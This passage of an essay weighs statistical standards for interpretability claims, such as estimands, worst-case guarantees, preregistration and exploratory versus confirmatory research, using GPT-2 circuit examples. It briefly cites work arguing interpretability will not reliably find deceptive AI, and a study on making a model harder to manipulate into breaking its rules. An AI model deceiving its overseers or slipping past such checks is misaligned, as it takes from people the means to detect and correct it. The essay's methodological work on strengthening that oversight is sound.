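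The estimand framework can express such a claim by changing the summary measure from a mean to a worst case. Let D be a finite set of IOI prompts, and let v be a fixed replacement for the heads outside the circuit. The worst case is

W = min Y(x; all heads outside the circuit ← v), over every x in D

If W is above zero, the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt in D. The population is now a set rather than a distribution, so the frequency of each kind of prompt no longer matters.

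Verifying the claim is difficult. Suppose D uses 15 templates, 100 names, 10 places and 10 objects. There are 9,900 ordered pairs of different names, so D contains 14.85 million prompts. A computer that processes 10,000 prompts a second could check them all in about 25 minutes. But if v comes from a three-name prompt and the claim has to hold for every choice of three other names, each IOI prompt has 912,576 possible counterparts. Checking all the pairs at the same rate would take about 43 years. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for arbitrary text, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens.

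Sampling doesn't solve this. If 1,000 random prompts from D reveal no failures, a researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but that still allows for more than 40,000 failures in D. Formal verification tools can sometimes cover many inputs at once by calculating limits on the network's outputs. These limits are often loose for attention layers, so a tool may fail to prove a true claim.

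A worst case can also depend on one strange prompt that nobody would write, so it can be a poor description of how a model usually works. And not every use of interpretability needs a guarantee. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that neither interpretability nor testing a model from the outside will be highly reliable, and that each should be one of several safeguards. To combine safeguards, developers need to know how often each one fails and how often they fail on the same inputs, and both of these are averages. A guarantee is more useful when a single failure would be unacceptable and D covers everything the system will encounter, which is seldom true of a chatbot.

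### When nobody knows the question yet

Early research often has no estimand because researchers don't yet know what to ask. Google DeepMind gives the example of a project by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before finding that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to that character. This led to a testable question: does keeping activations high in this direction make the model harder to manipulate into breaking its rules? Google DeepMind thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the team had started from proxy tasks.

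A commenter on the Google DeepMind post goes further and objects to planning research around its expected impact. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. The post answers that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that plenty already do because they enjoy it. It recommends that they set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a prediction that could test what they have found.

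The ICH's original E9 guideline for clinical trials allows both confirmatory trials, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, and exploratory trials, whose design can change as results come in. An exploratory trial might try several doses and measure many outcomes. It can suggest that a drug works but isn't enough to prove it.

The distinction matters because a search through many possibilities will find something by chance. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small for an effect that none of them has, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. On average, about seven heads will appear to have the effect, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99.9%. If the researcher then picks one of those heads and tests it on new prompts, the chance of a false positive is 5%. Exploring is harmless as long as the researcher doesn't present a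 result from the search as if it came from the test on new prompts.

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure for the confirmatory stage:

1. Predict. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it on models that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
2. Intervene. Change the mechanism, with controls and several strengths of intervention, and report the size of the effect.
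3. Validate. Test whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time. The hypothesis concerned parts of the network's state that don't vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the predicted cases were correct, and the method found 92.0% of all actual cases. Interventions on the mechanism broke it in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

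Of the 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet thresholds that Bugaud had registered in advance. This is perhaps the most encouraging result, because it shows that the procedure can reject ideas that a researcher thought worth testing. It is less clear how to apply the first stage to large language models, because researchers don't train hundreds of copies of a frontier model, as Bugaud could with small networks. They could test predictions on new prompts instead, but that would support a claim about one model rather than about models of that type. Registering a prediction also doesn't replace stating the estimand. For example, "Ablating this head will impair name copying" doesn't specify the replacement for the head's output, the prompts or the outcome.

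*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) offers a practical way to decide when to stop exploring. It audits an AI agent system whose modules have names borrowed from psychology and neuroscience, such as "dopamine system". The auditors ranked the most promising modules partly by whether there was a quantitative prediction to test and whether an experiment would reveal anything that reading the code wouldn't. They committed to numerical criteria before collecting data on each intervention, and recorded failures as prominently as successes. Similarly, an interpretability team could explore freely until someone can name a numerical result that would prove their idea wrong.

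Lan and colleagues also think that a new field benefits from a free-form start, but argue that interpretability researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards. Lin and Liu answer the objection that their proposal is premature by saying that they ask only for assumptions that researchers' interventions already require. This is a fair reply for a finished paper that makes a causal claim, but it doesn't give someone in the first week of a project a reason to write an estimand.

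### Standards can become boilerplate

If conferences required authors to state estimands or assumptions, many authors might paste in a standard paragraph. Lin and Liu raise this worry about their own disclosure protocol. They want guidance that helps reviewers tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for each method. The templates make the protocol easier to follow, but authors can also copy them into their papers as boilerplate. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they would keep guidelines minimal and open to revision.

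Clinical trials give some reason for concern that researchers can adopt the word "estimand" without the practice. In Cro and colleagues' review, more trials used the word than defined an estimand completely. But these trials reported results in 2020, and researchers must have planned most of them before the ICH adopted its addendum in late 2019. The review therefore doesn't show whether requiring estimands improves the practice or only makes the word more common.

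A stated estimand does have one advantage over a list of assumptions, because other people can check it against the code. The sentence "We assume that patching does not activate dormant pathways" could go into almost any patching paper unchanged. A sentence that specifies the head, the replacement, the prompts and the summary measure describes a particular experiment, and someone who reruns that experiment can find out whether the description is accurate.

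*CONFIRM* (2026) takes this further with a system that controls what AI agents may report when they analyse brain scans. The agent turns a research question into a plan precise enough for code to run, and the system freezes the plan before the agent fits any statistical models. Fixed code then runs the analysis, tries alternatives specified in the plan, and determines whether the agent may report the claim as supported. A similar system for circuit claims should be feasible, since the interventions are already code. It would detect whether a researcher changed the metric after seeing the results, but not whether the registered metric had much to do with the claim.

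### What evidence would help

Google DeepMind's team and Joshi et al. agree that proxies can mislead, but disagree about whether ruling out rival explanations is worth the effort. One could check by taking several methods that did equally well on a proxy task, testing only some of them against rival explanations, and then trying all of them on the next generation of models. If the methods that passed those tests fail as often as the untested ones, the extra testing isn't worth the effort.

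The dispute about subjectivity depends on how often reasonable definitions of the same label give different results. To test this, ten teams could each define truthfulness and apply their definition to the same model answers from before and after an intervention. If the teams mostly agree on the direction and rough size of the effect, the choice of definition is a minor problem. If they disagree on the direction, a claim about truthfulness means little unless it states the definition used.

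When the claim is a guarantee, researchers could take a set of prompts small enough to check completely, such as the 14.85 million in the example, and see whether the circuits with the best average scores also have the best worst-case scores. If so, average scores would be a way to choose which circuits are worth verifying without much computation.

Researchers could retest exploratory findings on new prompts, with the intervention and outcome fixed in advance. The more findings replicate, the weaker the case for registering predictions. To test whether stated estimands are boilerplate, two groups of researchers could read the same paper, with the estimand stated in only one version, and predict the result of a further test, such as the same ablation with the backup heads frozen. If the estimand doesn't improve their predictions, it probably doesn't give them any usable information.
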